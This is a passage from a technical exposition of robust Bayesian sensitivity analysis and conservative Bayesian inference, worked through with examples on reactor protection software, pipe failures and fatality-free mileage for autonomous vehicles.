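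In the example, half of the prior must lie at or below 0.0001, and the method places that half at 0.0001 at every step. Starting from a guess of 1, it places the other half at 0.000216 and obtains a posterior value of 0.99345. Using that value as the next guess, it moves the second half to 0.000359, and the posterior value drops to 0.99266. The third step moves the second half to 0.000376 and lowers the posterior value by less than 0.00001. The system's chance of handling the next 46 demands is therefore at least about 99.27%, whichever prior in the class is right.

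Salako and Muhammad report that the method converged quickly in every problem of this type that they checked. They also show that, with more intervals and a test without failures, the solution has one point that attracts probability, so the probability in each of the other intervals sits at the end nearest that point. If the test included failures, the solution also has a point that repels probability.

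After a failure, the worst prior puts all of the lowest interval's probability at a pfd of exactly 0. The failure rules that value out, so the interval contributes nothing to the posterior. If the assessor stated only two intervals, the posterior depends entirely on the upper one, whose probability can lie arbitrarily close to a pfd of 1. The lower bound on the probability of future success is then zero, however many demands the system has passed. The assessor therefore needs at least three intervals, which requires some evidence about how probability is divided above the lowest one.

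*Generalized moment theory and Bayesian robustness analysis for hierarchical mixture models* (Betrò, Bodini and Guglielmi, 2006) removes the division for moment classes in a different way. It divides each prior by its average likelihood, which makes the denominator equal to 1 for every member of the class. The remaining problem is a linear semi-infinite programme, which has a finite number of unknowns but a linear constraint for each possible value of the parameter. Existing algorithms can solve such problems. With m moment conditions, an optimal prior again needs at most m + 1 points. The paper applies the method to models in which the unknown is itself a probability distribution, where a computer can only approximate the infinitely many possibilities.

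### Sets built around one prior

An analyst who already has a reasonable prior may find it easier to say how wrong it could be. A density-ratio class expresses this possible error with a lower and an upper curve. *Robust Bayesian methods using amortized simulation-based inference* (Wang, Evans and Nott, 2025) defines the class as containing every prior for which some multiple of the density lies between the two curves everywhere.

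The lower posterior probability of a claim again has the form a/(a + b). Once both curves are multiplied by the likelihood, a is the area under the lower curve where the claim is true, and b is the area under the upper curve where it is false. If the original curves are half and twice the uniform density, the posterior probability of the reactor claim lies between 0.961 and 0.997. If they are a tenth and ten times the uniform density, the lower value is about 0.50.

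Updating every prior in a density-ratio class produces another density-ratio class, so the analyst only has to update the two curves when new data arrive. Wang and colleagues note that no other type of class keeps its form both under updating and when the analyst averages out some of the unknowns. The class also excludes spikes, because the upper curve limits how high a density can go, but it allows sudden jumps. The prior that gives 0.961 has a density four times as high just above 0.001 as just below it, and an engineer would have little reason to believe in such a jump.

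Obtaining the curves from an expert is harder. Pericchi says that assessing them can be very difficult, and mentions a proposal to use the expert's own prior as the lower curve and a flat, non-informative one as the upper, scaled so that they touch at the peak. Wang and colleagues describe a longer procedure by Rinderknecht and co-workers for a single unknown. The expert expresses uncertainty about several quantiles by giving a range for each. The analyst then chooses plausible shapes for the curves and uses a computer to find the closest pair consistent with those ranges.

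The epsilon-contamination class requires less from the expert, who supplies one prior and a number ε, the share of that prior that could be wrong. The class contains every mixture that gives weight 1 − ε to the stated prior and weight ε to some other distribution, called the contamination. In the simplest version, the contamination can be any distribution. *Robust Predictive Uncertainty and Double Descent in Contaminated Bayesian Random Features* (Caprio, Papagiannouli and colleagues, 2026) describes this as letting an adversary place a fraction ε of the prior's probability.

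The bounds on a posterior probability then follow in a few lines. Let m be the average likelihood under the stated prior, and P₀ the posterior probability that this prior gives to the claim. Let c₁ be the part of the contamination's average likelihood that comes from values where the claim is true, and c₂ the part from values where it is false. The mixed prior gives the claim a posterior probability of

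((1 − ε)mP₀ + εc₁) / ((1 − ε)m + εc₁ + εc₂).

Increasing c₂ raises only the denominator, so it lowers the answer. Increasing c₁ raises the numerator and the denominator by the same amount, which cannot lower a fraction that is at most 1. The worst contamination therefore makes c₁ zero and c₂ as large as possible, by putting all its probability on the value with the highest likelihood among those where the claim is false. Call that likelihood L₀. The best contamination does the reverse and uses the highest likelihood among values where the claim is true, L₁. The bounds are

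lower = (1 − ε)mP₀ / ((1 − ε)m + εL₀),

upper = ((1 − ε)mP₀ + εL₁) / ((1 − ε)m + εL₁).

Al-Labadi and Evans (2015) prove an equivalent pair of formulas in *Optimal Robustness Results for Some Bayesian Procedures* and credit them to Huber's 1973 paper. The formulas are also consistent with the earlier result about vertices. Cozman notes that when the unknown has finitely many possible values, the vertices of this class are the priors that put all the contamination on a single value.

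For the reactor, let the stated prior be uniform and let ε be 0.1. The uniform prior gives a run of 4,602 successes an average probability of 1/4,603, so m is about 0.000217, and P₀ is 0.990. Where the claim is false, the likelihood is highest just above 0.001, where it is 0.999⁴⁶⁰², or about 0.0100. Where the claim is true, it is highest at a pfd of 0, where it equals 1. The lower value is then

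(0.9 × 0.000217 × 0.990) / (0.9 × 0.000217 + 0.1 × 0.0100) ≈ 0.16,

and the upper value is 0.99998. An assessor who trusts the uniform prior completely has 99% confidence in the claim. One who allows that a tenth of it may be wrong can guarantee only 16%.

The prior responsible for this fall puts its extra 10% just above 0.001. This lowers the probability of the claim before the test only from 0.001 to 0.0009, but it makes the test result much more likely if the claim is false. Under the uniform prior, nearly all of the probability that the claim is false lies on much higher pfds, which the test almost rules out. A system with a pfd of 0.01 would have less than one chance in 10¹⁹ of passing 4,602 demands. A system with a pfd just above 0.001 would pass about 1% of the time. That is 46 times the average probability of passing under the uniform prior, so the added 10% grows to about 84% of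 the posterior.

The lower value therefore falls further the more poorly the stated prior predicted the test. If the stated prior is instead 1,000(1 − p)⁹⁹⁹, its mean is close to 0.001 and it gives the clean run a probability of about 18%. The lower value under the same 10% contamination is then 0.990. With the uniform prior, the assessor would need 11,766 failure-free demands to raise the lower value to 0.99.

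Even a small ε matters here. With the uniform prior, the lower value is 0.95 when ε is 0.001 and 0.68 when ε is 0.01. Few experts could say which ε describes their doubt. Caprio and colleagues recommend that analysts without relevant information report results for a range of values of ε, and they leave choosing ε automatically to future work.

Contamination is part of the problem because it can add up to ε to the probability of any event, however rare. Before the test, the uniform prior gives the reactor claim a probability of 0.001, and 10% contamination widens this to a range of 0.0009 to 0.1009. It can also add up to 0.1 to the probability of the narrow range just above 0.001. Ruggeri describes a stricter neighbourhood, in which an event with a prior probability of at most one half can gain or lose no more than a fraction ε of that probability. With ε = 0.1, the claim's prior probability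 stays between 0.0009 and 0.0011, and its posterior probability stays above 0.98. To use this neighbourhood, the assessor has to be confident that the stated prior is nearly right even about rare events, which is a much stronger belief than contamination requires.

### Limits on shape

Restricting the shape of the prior can also exclude spikes. Suppose an engineer will say only that the prior density never rises, so that no range of pfds is more probable than a range of the same width closer to 0. Every such prior is a mixture of uniform priors that run from 0 to some value t. When t is below 1, the prior leaves out the highest pfds, which cannot lower the probability of the claim. After the test, each of these uniform priors therefore gives the claim a probability of at least 0.990, and so does any mixture of them.

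The uniform prior attains the lower value over this set, 0.990, so for this claim it is the most pessimistic prior whose density never rises. This is a better reason to use it than ignorance, provided that the engineer can defend the belief about the density's shape. An engineer who knows of a fault that would cause about one failure in 500 demands could not defend that belief, because the prior should then have a peak near 0.002.

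Requiring the contamination to have a single peak, without fixing its location, would achieve little, because a narrow peak just above 0.001 does almost as much damage as a spike there. For this reason, one of the three types of contamination that Berger and Berliner studied requires the mixed prior to keep a single peak, and Sivaganesan also requires that peak to stay where it was in the original prior. In one of Sivaganesan's examples, the prior is normal with mean 0 and variance 2, and a measurement of 1 has a standard error of 1. The usual 95% interval for the unknown runs from −0.93 to 2.27. With 10% contamination of this kind, the posterior probability of that interval stays between 0.945 and 0.951. The formulas for arbitrary contamination give bounds of 0.86 and 0.96.

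The extreme priors in Sivaganesan's class are flat over one or two stretches and follow the original prior elsewhere, so they look far more like priors an expert might hold. They also take more work to find, because the upper bound requires a search over one number and the lower bound can require a search over three. Sivaganesan and Berger (1989), in *Ranges of Posterior Measures for Priors with Unimodal Contaminations*, had earlier found the ranges of posterior means, variances and probabilities when the contamination itself has a single peak.

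A shape limit can be just as useful with a quantile class. Ruggeri reports an example by Berger and O'Hagan with the same normal prior and a measurement of 1.5. Under that prior, the posterior probability that the unknown lies between 1 and 2 is 0.39. If the analyst keeps only the prior's probabilities for six intervals, the posterior probability can be anywhere from 0.265 to 0.625. Also requiring the prior to have a single peak narrows the range to 0.353 to 0.473.

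Ruggeri complains that the bounds are easy to compute for some "useless classes", such as arbitrary contamination, and hard for some meaningful ones, such as single-peaked priors with moment conditions. Arbitrary contamination does describe belief poorly, but its bounds can still be a useful first check. They contain the bounds for every more restricted kind of contamination with the same stated prior and ε, so if they are acceptable, the analyst does not need the harder calculation.

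### More than one unknown

These choices become harder when a problem has several unknowns. *Bayesian robustness with shape-constrained priors and mixture priors*, a doctoral thesis that Berger supervised at Purdue, examines several competing definitions of symmetry and of a single peak in more than one dimension. An expert who says that the prior has one peak may not have a particular definition in mind. The thesis also considers classes of mixtures of smooth distributions, where the main difficulty is translating the expert's knowledge into a suitable class. Pericchi finds mixture classes quite useful in high dimensions because they are so smooth, and considers quantile classes unsuitable there unless the shape of the priors is also restricted.

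For density-ratio classes, the analyst can elicit a pair of curves for each unknown and multiply them together. Wang and colleagues warn that this gives very cautious bounds when there are many unknowns. Varying the prior for one unknown at a time, with the other priors fixed, is more manageable, but it cannot show what happens if several priors are wrong together.

Sometimes an expert knows about each unknown separately but not about how they are related. Suppose a protection system has two channels, and each has a 10% chance of having a pfd above 0.001. Without any assumption about how the two pfds are related, the chance that both are above 0.001 can be anything from 0 to 10%. Treating them as independent would give 1%. The wider range allows for the possibility that both channels share a design mistake.

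Salako and Muhammad also consider an expert who can give a full prior density for one unknown but nothing for the other. The analyst divides the range of the first unknown into narrow strips, uses the density to find the probability of each strip, and solves the problem as if only those probabilities were known. As the strips become narrower, the computed bound approaches the true one, and a formula gives an upper limit on the remaining error. Because the density spreads the first unknown over a continuous range, the worst-case prior cannot consist of a few points. In one earlier reliability problem of this kind, the worst-case prior had its probability along line segments.

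## Judging an inference by the gap between its bounds

A robust Bayesian analyst computes the gap between the bounds over a set of priors and calls the inference robust if the gap is small. The analyst can then use any convenient prior in the set. If the gap is large, Ruggeri recommends asking the experts for more detail, which removes priors from the set, or collecting more data. If neither is possible, the analyst can still use one convenient prior and report the range alongside the result.

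### Closing a wide gap

In one application, Ruggeri considers the accident rate per worker at a company. The set contains every prior with quartiles at 0.38, 0.58 and 0.98. With the data for 1988, the expected rate ranges from 0.05 to 0.58, which is of little use for planning. Ruggeri finds that the lowest of the four intervals defined by the quartiles contributes most to the sensitivity. Splitting that interval to specify the prior in more detail there narrows the range to 0.15–0.24.

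Information about the prior's shape can narrow the bounds as much as extra numerical information. In Berger and O'Hagan's six-interval example (1988), the posterior probability that the unknown lies between 0 and 1 can be anywhere from 0.208 to 0.600. Requiring the prior to have a single peak narrows this range to 0.322 to 0.447, about a third of its former width, and Ruggeri counts the result as robust.

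An analyst could close any gap by discarding priors until only one was left, so a refinement is useful only if the expert believes the added detail. In *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling*, Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues (2021) similarly caution modellers against repeatedly adjusting priors until the paper's diagnostic stops giving warnings.

### The gap depends on the set and on the data

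The same reactor test, 4,602 demands without failure, gives very different gaps for the sets of priors described so far. The claim is again that the pfd is at most 0.001.

| Set of priors | Lower value | Upper value | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Densities b(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹, with b from 1 to 10 | 0.9900 | 0.9901 | 0.0001 |
| Density never rises | 0.990 | 1 | 0.010 |
| 50% probability of a pfd at or below 0.0001 | 0.984 | 1 | 0.016 |
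| Density between half and twice the uniform | 0.961 | 0.997 | 0.036 |
| Uniform prior with 10% arbitrary contamination | 0.16 | 0.99998 | 0.84 |

The gap of 0.0001 mostly reflects how alike the priors in that family are. Adding priors to a set can never narrow the gap, so a small gap is impressive only when the set is broad. A wide gap is most worrying when the set is narrow, because then even priors that an expert could hardly tell apart lead to different answers.

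The gap also depends on the data. In Berger's textbook example, a normal and a Cauchy prior with the same median and quartiles give posterior means of 1.37 and 1.27 after a measurement of 2. After a measurement of 4.5 the means are 3.09 and 4.09, and after 10 they are almost 3 apart. An analyst who compared the two priors only on small measurements would have called the inference robust.

### When a gap counts as small

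The size of a gap depends on the units. Suppose that the posterior mean pfd is 0.000001 under one prior and 0.0001 under another. The gap is 0.000099, which is much smaller than a gap of 0.016 in a posterior probability, but over a million demands on a fleet of such systems, the expected number of failures is 1 under the first prior and 100 under the second.

A logarithmic scale would show that hundredfold difference, but it would show the same difference between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, where it may not matter. It also fails when the lower value is zero. For the assessor who is 50% confident in the engineering goal, the posterior mean pfd after the test can be anything from 0 to about 0.00016. This mean approaches 0 when half of the prior probability is at a pfd of 0 and the other half is at a pfd close to 1, which the test rules out.

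One way to remove the units is to compare the gap with the uncertainty that would remain even if the prior were right. *Covariances, Robustness, and Variational Bayes* (2017) suggests using the posterior standard deviation as a guide, since an analyst can neglect prior sensitivity that is much smaller than this. Ruggeri describes a related measure called relative sensitivity. Let ρ₀ be the posterior mean that the analyst reports, and let ρ and V be the posterior mean and variance under another prior in the set. The measure is the largest value over the set of

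(ρ − ρ₀)² / V.

If the other prior is the right one, the best estimate is ρ, and its expected squared error is V. Reporting ρ₀ instead raises this error to V + (ρ − ρ₀)². The ratio (ρ − ρ₀)²/V is therefore the proportional increase in expected squared error from using the wrong prior.

In Berger's example, suppose the analyst reports the Cauchy answer but the normal prior is right. The posterior variance under the normal prior is 0.69 for any measurement. After a measurement of 1, the wrong prior increases the expected squared error by about 4%. After a measurement of 10, it makes that error more than 13 times as large.

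This calibration suits problems in which squared error fairly describes how much an error matters, but it can mislead in safety work. Under the uniform prior, the posterior standard deviation of the reactor's pfd after 4,602 successes is about 0.00022. The gap between 0.000001 and 0.0001 is less than half of that, so it would count as small despite the hundredfold difference in expected failures.

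*Covariances, Robustness, and Variational Bayes* also allows a more practical test, under which even a gap much larger than the posterior standard deviation is acceptable if it would not change any decision. Ruggeri's study of gas escapes from cast-iron pipes illustrates this test. A company wanted to know which of eight classes of pipe to replace first, and 14 of its experts supplied the prior information. When Ruggeri used only the quartiles of their opinions, the expected failure rate per kilometre per year was between 0.147 and 0.305 for narrow, shallow pipes under traffic and between 0.116 and 0.167 for wide, shallow pipes under traffic. Because these ranges overlap, either class could have had the higher rate.

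With seven quantiles instead of three, the ranges were 0.187 to 0.249 and 0.127 to 0.147. The upper value for the narrow pipes is still a third higher than the lower one, so the range is a poor basis for a repair budget. But the narrow pipes now have the highest expected rate of all eight classes under every prior in the set, so the company knows which pipes to start with.

### Local sensitivity

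The gap measures global sensitivity because it covers every prior in a set. Local sensitivity is the rate at which the answer changes under very small departures from one chosen prior. It is a derivative, so calculating it requires no search for extreme priors.

In the reactor example, the derivative shows that the answer is fragile, but it estimates the bounds poorly unless the contamination is tiny. The uniform prior gives the claim a posterior probability of 0.990. If ε is the share of arbitrary contamination, the slope of the lower value at ε = 0 is about −46. For ε = 0.001, this slope gives an estimate of about 0.944, close to the exact value of 0.946. For ε = 0.01, the estimate is 0.53 and the exact value is 0.68. For ε = 0.1, the estimate is −3.6, which is impossible for a probability, and the exact value is 0.16.

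Giacomini, Kitagawa and Read (2021), in *Robust Bayesian Analysis for Econometrics*, prefer global analysis partly because a range of posterior means is easier to interpret than the derivative used in local analysis. The usual argument against global analysis is that it is harder to compute. *Sensitivity analysis for Bayesian hierarchical models* (2013) calls it desirable but impractical for models with several layers of unknowns. Local methods can quickly show which priors in such a model need more thought. They can also guide a global analysis, as when Ruggeri used a derivative to find the interval to split in the accident example.

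Kallioinen and colleagues designed a local method for everyday use. Their software strengthens or weakens the prior by raising its density to a power slightly above or below 1. A normal prior keeps its centre but becomes narrower or wider. The software then reweights the analyst's existing posterior draws, so the model usually does not need to be refitted. It measures how far the posterior moves, and a score of 0.05 or more counts as sensitivity. For a standard normal posterior, a score of 0.05 corresponds to a shift in the mean of roughly 0.3 standard deviations when the power doubles or halves. They advise modellers to change the threshold if a smaller or larger shift would matter in their problem.

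They tried the method on a model that predicts body fat from 13 measurements, such as height and waist size. Every coefficient had the same normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which seemed reasonable. The coefficient for wrist circumference scored 0.12, and no other scored above 0.03. Wrists vary much less than abdomens, so the wrist coefficient has to be larger to have a similar effect, and the prior was pulling it towards zero. After they rescaled the priors to match the spread of each measurement, the wrist estimate moved from −1.45 to −1.86 and its score fell to 0.00.

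A low score shows only that the inference is insensitive to the kind of change the method makes. Raising a uniform density to any power leaves it uniform, so this diagnostic would show no sensitivity to the uniform prior in the reactor example, even though contaminating that prior slightly has a large effect.

Thresholds for local measures may also not carry over from one study to another. Clarke and Gustafson (1998), in *On the overall sensitivity of the posterior distribution to its inputs*, measured the fastest rate at which a posterior can change when the prior, the model and the data all change slightly. In a simulation with a correct model and a well-centred prior, this rate was 1.80 after five observations, 4.92 after ten and 12.42 after twenty, while the prior's share of the sensitivity fell from 13% to 1%. The rate rose because more data make the posterior narrower, so a small shift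 produces a larger change on their scale. A fixed threshold would therefore flag the largest sample even though the prior matters least there.

Odnoblyudova, Dellaporta and Briol (2026), in *A computationally-tractable measure of global sensitivity for sampling-based Bayesian inference*, say that analysts rarely carry out global analysis and usually try a few alternative priors instead, which can miss plausible priors that would change the answer. Most existing global methods need either a simple model or a new simulation for each prior. Their method needs only one set of draws, from the posterior under a reference prior. It averages, over these draws, the squared difference between the slopes of the reference and alternative log posterior densities. For many common families of priors, the largest average over a box of parameter settings occurs at a corner, so the analyst has to check only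 the corners.

The value of the average is hard to interpret, and it changes if the analyst works with, say, the logarithm of the pfd instead of the pfd. Odnoblyudova and colleagues therefore recommend using the average for comparisons, such as whether the posterior is more sensitive to one part of the prior than to another.

### Priors with heavy tails

An analyst can limit sensitivity, rather than measure it, by choosing a suitable prior. Berger lists flat-tailed distributions, whose density falls slowly far from the centre, among the "inherently robust procedures".

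A Cauchy prior has little influence on the estimate when the measurement is far from zero, whereas a normal prior's influence keeps growing with the distance. With a standard error of 1, the posterior density peaks where the distance from the measurement equals the downward slope of the logarithm of the prior density. For the normal prior with variance 2.19, this slope at a value θ is θ/2.19, so the prior pulls every estimate about 31% of the way back to zero, by 0.31 after a measurement of 1 and by 3.13 after a measurement of 10. For the Cauchy prior, the slope is 2θ/(1 + θ²), which shrinks towards zero when θ is large. Its pull on the posterior mean is 0.48 after a measurement of 1, rises to 0.73 after a measurement of 2, and falls to 0.20 after a measurement of 10.

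Cook (2008) describes a similar result in *robust priors* for data consisting of successes and failures. The influence of a conjugate prior, the conventional choice because it keeps the algebra simple, grows without limit as its centre moves away from the data, while the influence of a Cauchy prior stays bounded. Cook adds that, in this sense, a Cauchy prior meant to be informative can be less informative than a conjugate prior meant to be vague.

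When a heavy-tailed prior conflicts with the data, the posterior follows the data, which is a mistake if a faulty instrument produced the measurement of 10. Heavy tails also protect only against surprises far from the centre of the prior. The contamination that would most damage the reactor claim lies just above 0.001, and heavier tails would not show the assessor how much difference it makes.

### Gaps that more data cannot close

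Collecting data narrows the gap only if the data are informative about the part of the prior that is in doubt. Suppose engineers test the two channels of a protection system separately, on different occasions, and very long tests show that each channel fails on 1% of demands. The system fails only when both channels fail on the same demand, and the tests don't show how often this happens. The chance could be anywhere from 0, if the channels never fail together, to 0.01, if they always do.

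Economists call a quantity like this set-identified, because unlimited data would determine only a set of possible values, called the identified set. Here the set runs from 0 to 0.01. An assessor who assumes the channels fail independently gets a chance of 0.0001, while one who spreads the prior evenly over the identified set gets an average of 0.005. Their answers differ by a factor of 50 even with unlimited test data.

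Giacomini and colleagues explain this by splitting the prior in two. Here φ is what can be learned from the data, the two separate pfds, and θ is the quantity of interest, the chance that both channels fail. The data update the revisable prior for φ but not the unrevisable conditional prior for θ given φ, because the likelihood is the same for every θ in the identified set. The posterior for θ is an average of these conditional priors, weighted by the posterior for φ.

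The overall prior for θ can still change. If the tests show that one channel is better than the assessor expected, the highest possible chance of a joint failure falls. A difference between the prior and the posterior therefore does not prove that the data can determine θ.

Giacomini and Kitagawa (2021), in *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models*, keep a single prior for φ but allow every prior for θ given φ. The analyst simulates values of φ from its posterior and finds the lowest and highest possible θ for each. The averages of these end points are the lower and upper posterior means. For the two channels, the lower mean is essentially 0 and the upper mean is the posterior average of the smaller pfd. The lower posterior probability of a claim is the posterior probability that the whole identified set satisfies it. Once the tests establish that both pfds are 0.01, the claim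 that joint failures occur on at most 0.001 of demands has a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 1.

As the data accumulate, the range of posterior means approaches the true identified set, provided that the set has no holes. A standard Bayesian interval from a single prior eventually lies strictly inside the identified set, so it makes the answer look more certain than the data justify. Engineers could narrow the range by testing both channels on the same demands, but not by running more tests on each channel separately.

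*Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (2026) avoids the prior that data cannot revise by treating the identified set itself as the unknown. The analyst puts a prior only on what the data can reveal, and under suitable conditions the posterior concentrates on the true set. For the two channels, the analyst would draw a conclusion about the interval from 0 to 0.01, but not about where in it the answer lies.

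The problem is common in macroeconomics, where researchers often identify a shock only by whether it raises or lowers prices and output. *Sign Restrictions and Supply-demand Decompositions of Inflation* (2026) applies Giacomini and Kitagawa's method to estimates of how much supply and demand each contributed to inflation. Earlier estimates used a uniform prior on the unidentified part.

The gap can be narrow in such models. In *Fast Posterior Sampling in Tightly Identified SVARs Using 'Soft' Sign Restrictions* (2026), the range of posterior medians for the effects of an oil supply shock tends to be narrow, and the robust intervals are similar to the standard ones. The assumptions had already confined these effects to a small set, so the prior that the data cannot revise could have little effect on the results. The paper notes that in some other applications, robust methods showed that much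 of the apparent information in the posterior came from that prior.

### Large sets and neighbourhoods of a benchmark

A range from 0 to 0.01 may be correct, but it does not help much with a decision. Bonhomme (2019), in *Discussion of “Estimation under Ambiguity”*, objects that the worst case over a large set of priors may be uninformative. Economists often add prior information to their models because the data alone are not informative enough, and allowing every prior discards that information.

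Giacomini, Kitagawa and Uhlig address this problem by keeping only priors close to a benchmark that the analyst finds partly credible. They measure closeness by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average, under the alternative prior, of the logarithm of the ratio of that prior's density to the benchmark's. The analyst chooses the largest divergence to allow.

Suppose the benchmark for the two channels spreads probability evenly between 0 and 0.01. With a maximum divergence of 0.1, the posterior mean chance of a joint failure lies between 0.0037 and 0.0063. With a maximum of 1, it lies between 0.0014 and 0.0086. These ranges are more useful than 0 to 0.01, but an engineer would struggle to say whether a maximum divergence of 0.1 or 1 describes the doubt about the benchmark. Bonhomme suggests that building more economic structure into the benchmark and its neighbourhood could make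 the analysis easier to interpret.

A neighbourhood of this kind also leaves out any possibility that the benchmark excludes. If the benchmark assigns probability 1 to the channels being independent, any other prior has an infinite divergence from it, so the neighbourhood contains only the benchmark. The gap is then zero, even though independence is the assumption that most needs checking.

Giacomini, Kitagawa and Alessio Volpicella offer an alternative that can start from such a benchmark. They average a model with a single prior and a model with a set of priors. With 90% of the weight on independence and 10% on the unrestricted set, the posterior mean chance of a joint failure is between 0.00009 and 0.00109. In some problems the weights can change with the data, but separate tests of the two channels leave them unchanged because both models predict the same test results. The assessor therefore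 has to justify the 90% weight on other grounds.

Giacomini and colleagues recommend publishing the robust results alongside the standard ones. Readers who see both 0.0001 and the range from 0 to 0.01 can tell that the precision of the first figure comes from assuming independence.

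## Judging a claim by its worst posterior value

When regulators licensed Sizewell B, they accepted a pfd of 0.001 for its software-based protection system because of the quality of the production process and an extensive static analysis. Representative testing that supported the figure with high confidence came only later. Bishop and colleagues note that it was never clear how confident the assessors were in 0.001, how confident the regulator needed them to be, or how the plant's safety case should handle the remaining doubt. The international standard IEC 61508 sets target failure probabilities for safety systems, but at the time it did not mention how confident an assessor should be that a system meets them.

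CBI grew out of an informal argument that assessors sometimes used to get around the doubt. Someone who was 99% confident of a pfd below 0.00001 might claim only 0.001 and treat that figure as certain. A single number is easy to use in the safety case for the whole plant, where a separate distribution for every subsystem would soon become unmanageable.

### A figure for the next demand

The plant calculation needs the probability that the system fails on its next demand. For an assessor with a full prior, this is the prior mean of the pfd. Bishop and colleagues consider an assessor who states only one belief, that the pfd is at most y with probability 1 − x, so that x is the doubt. The mean is largest if the probability 1 − x sits at y and the rest sits at 1, where the system fails every time. It is then

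y(1 − x) + x = x + y − xy.

The formula is symmetric in x and y, so the figure can never be smaller than the doubt. With 99% confidence in 0.00001, the figure is about 0.01, ten times the 0.001 that the assessor hoped to claim. To justify 0.001 from a belief about 0.0001, an assessor would need 99.91% confidence in that belief. Prior belief alone therefore rarely justifies the informal argument.

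Even a short test greatly improves the figure. A single success rules out a pfd of exactly 1, so the worst prior must put the assessor's doubt at a lower pfd, at which the system could plausibly have passed. Bishop and colleagues prove that this prior still puts all its probability on just two values. The table gives their worst-case probabilities of failure on the next demand for an assessor who is 90% or 99% confident that the pfd is below 0.0005.

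| Failure-free demands | 90% prior confidence | 99% prior confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10045 | 0.010495 |
| 1 | 0.026821 | 0.003011 |
| 10 | 0.004235 | 0.000852 |
| 50 | 0.001278 | 0.000573 |
| 1,000 | 0.000539 | 0.000504 |

With 99% confidence, 50 successes reduce the worst-case value from 0.010495 to 0.000573. The worst prior then puts its remaining 1% at a pfd of about 0.02. A system that bad passes all 50 demands about 36% of the time, so the successes are only weak evidence against it. A pfd of 0.1 would be worse, but a system with that pfd would pass all 50 only about one time in 200.

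No amount of testing takes the figure below 0.0005. The worst prior puts all 99% of the probability at 0.0005, the top of its range, and Bayes' theorem cannot give probability to values that had none in the prior. As successes accumulate, the other point loses weight and moves down towards 0.0005, so the average approaches 0.0005. An assessor who had watched a million demands without a failure would find this absurd. Bishop and colleagues agree that it is too conservative to represent what a real expert believes.

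As one remedy, the assessor can state a further belief about some smaller value, such as 0.00005. The figure can then fall as far as that value, but experts are poor at judging such small pfds. The assessor can instead give some probability to the software having no faults. An expert might reason that the system does one simple thing and that formal verification supports its correctness, so the developers may have got it completely right. Bishop and colleagues think experts would find this easier to defend than a claim that a complex system certainly has faults but almost never fails.

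Suppose that the assessor assigns 50 of the 99 percentage points to a pfd of exactly 0. The worst-case figure is then 0.000318 after 50 successes and 0.000189 after 1,000. Even a 10% belief that the pfd is 0 brings the figure to 0.000484 after 100 successes. With enough successes, the figure falls towards zero however small that initial belief was.

### Confidence in a bound

A regulator may instead ask how confident the assessor is that the pfd is at most some bound b. The reactor assessor with 50% confidence in an engineering goal was one example. In general, let θ be the prior confidence that the system meets a stricter goal, g, and suppose the system passes n demands without failure.

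The worst prior again puts θ exactly at g and the remaining 1 − θ just above b. It leaves nothing between g and b, because any probability there would count in favour of the claim. The lowest posterior confidence is

θ(1 − g)ⁿ / (θ(1 − g)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ).

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, prove a more general version that allows for failures during the test. Without failures, the formula is easier to use as odds. The worst-case odds on the claim are

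θ/(1 − θ) × ((1 − g)/(1 − b))ⁿ.

Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a system's failure probability meets a goal of 0.0001, and a regulator asks whether it is below 0.001. In the worst case, the odds that it is start at 9 to 1, and each success multiplies them by about 1.0009. Reaching 95% confidence, or odds of 19 to 1, takes 830 successes, and reaching 99%, or odds of 99 to 1, takes 2,663. With a uniform prior, the same confidence levels take 2,994 and 4,602 successes.

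The prior confidence matters much more than the strictness of the goal. If the assessor is only 50% confident in the same goal, reaching 95% takes 3,270 successes. If the confidence stays at 90% but the goal becomes a pfd of 0, reaching 95% takes 747 successes, only 83 fewer than with the original goal. A claimed bound close to the goal requires a much longer test, and a bound of 0.0002 would need about 7,500 successes for 95% confidence. If the claimed bound is stricter than the goal, the lowest confidence is zero however long the test, because the worst prior puts the whole 90% at 0.0001.

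### Autonomous vehicles

Zhao and colleagues apply the formula to self-driving cars. Miles take the place of demands, and the unknown is the probability of a fatality per mile. For human drivers in the United States in 2013, this probability was 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, or about one fatality in 92 million miles. Zhao and colleagues assume a company aims to make its cars a hundred times safer than human drivers, and ask how many fatality-free miles would give 95% confidence that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers.

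A widely cited RAND Corporation study had calculated, using classical statistics, that 275 million miles were needed. Under CBI, an assessor who is already 90% confident that the cars meet the company's goal needs only 69 million miles, while one who is 10% confident needs 476 million. When Zhao and colleagues wrote, Waymo, one of the leading developers, had driven a little over 20 million autonomous miles on public roads.

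The saving of about 200 million miles comes entirely from the assessor's initial 90% confidence. The road test only has to raise that confidence to 95%, whereas the classical calculation ignores anything learned before the test. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the initial confidence could rest on a simple safety subsystem that does not use machine learning, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. The assessor could also look at how many similar systems, verified in a similar way, turned out to be free of dangerous faults. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that finding support for such strong beliefs needs more research. Until that support exists, the figure of 69 million miles is conditional on the 90%, and a regulator should examine the 90% as closely as the mileage.

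The same study considers a car that has driven 69 million miles in one city and is about to move to another. An assessor who is certain that the car is no more dangerous in the new city needs no further miles. One who is 99% sure needs about 19 million miles in the new city, and one who is 80% sure needs about 170 million. The last figure is higher than the 69 million miles that would be enough to assess the car in the new city from scratch. This is because an assessor who starts from scratch assumes 90% confidence that the car meets the goal there, while the assessor in the transfer calculation has only a weaker belief about how the two cities compare.

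*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) lets the assessor state both kinds of belief for a car that has driven in winter and will now drive in summer. In the paper's example, 1,000 winter driving scenarios without a failure replace about 120 summer ones. Further winter driving helps less and less because it cannot rule out that summer is worse.

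### The price of leaving the prior open

In Salako and Muhammad's comparison with a uniform prior, the required test grew from 4,602 to 46,861 failure-free demands, for a target probability of about 0.99 that the system handles the next 46 demands.

The difference arises because the worst prior places all of the 99.99% that must lie above 0.0001 at about 0.00024. A system with that pfd would handle the next 46 demands with probability 0.989, just short of the target, and would pass a test of 4,602 demands one time in three. The uniform prior assigns a probability of only 0.0009 to all the pfds between 0.0001 and 0.001, and nearly all the rest to far worse systems that would almost certainly fail during the test.

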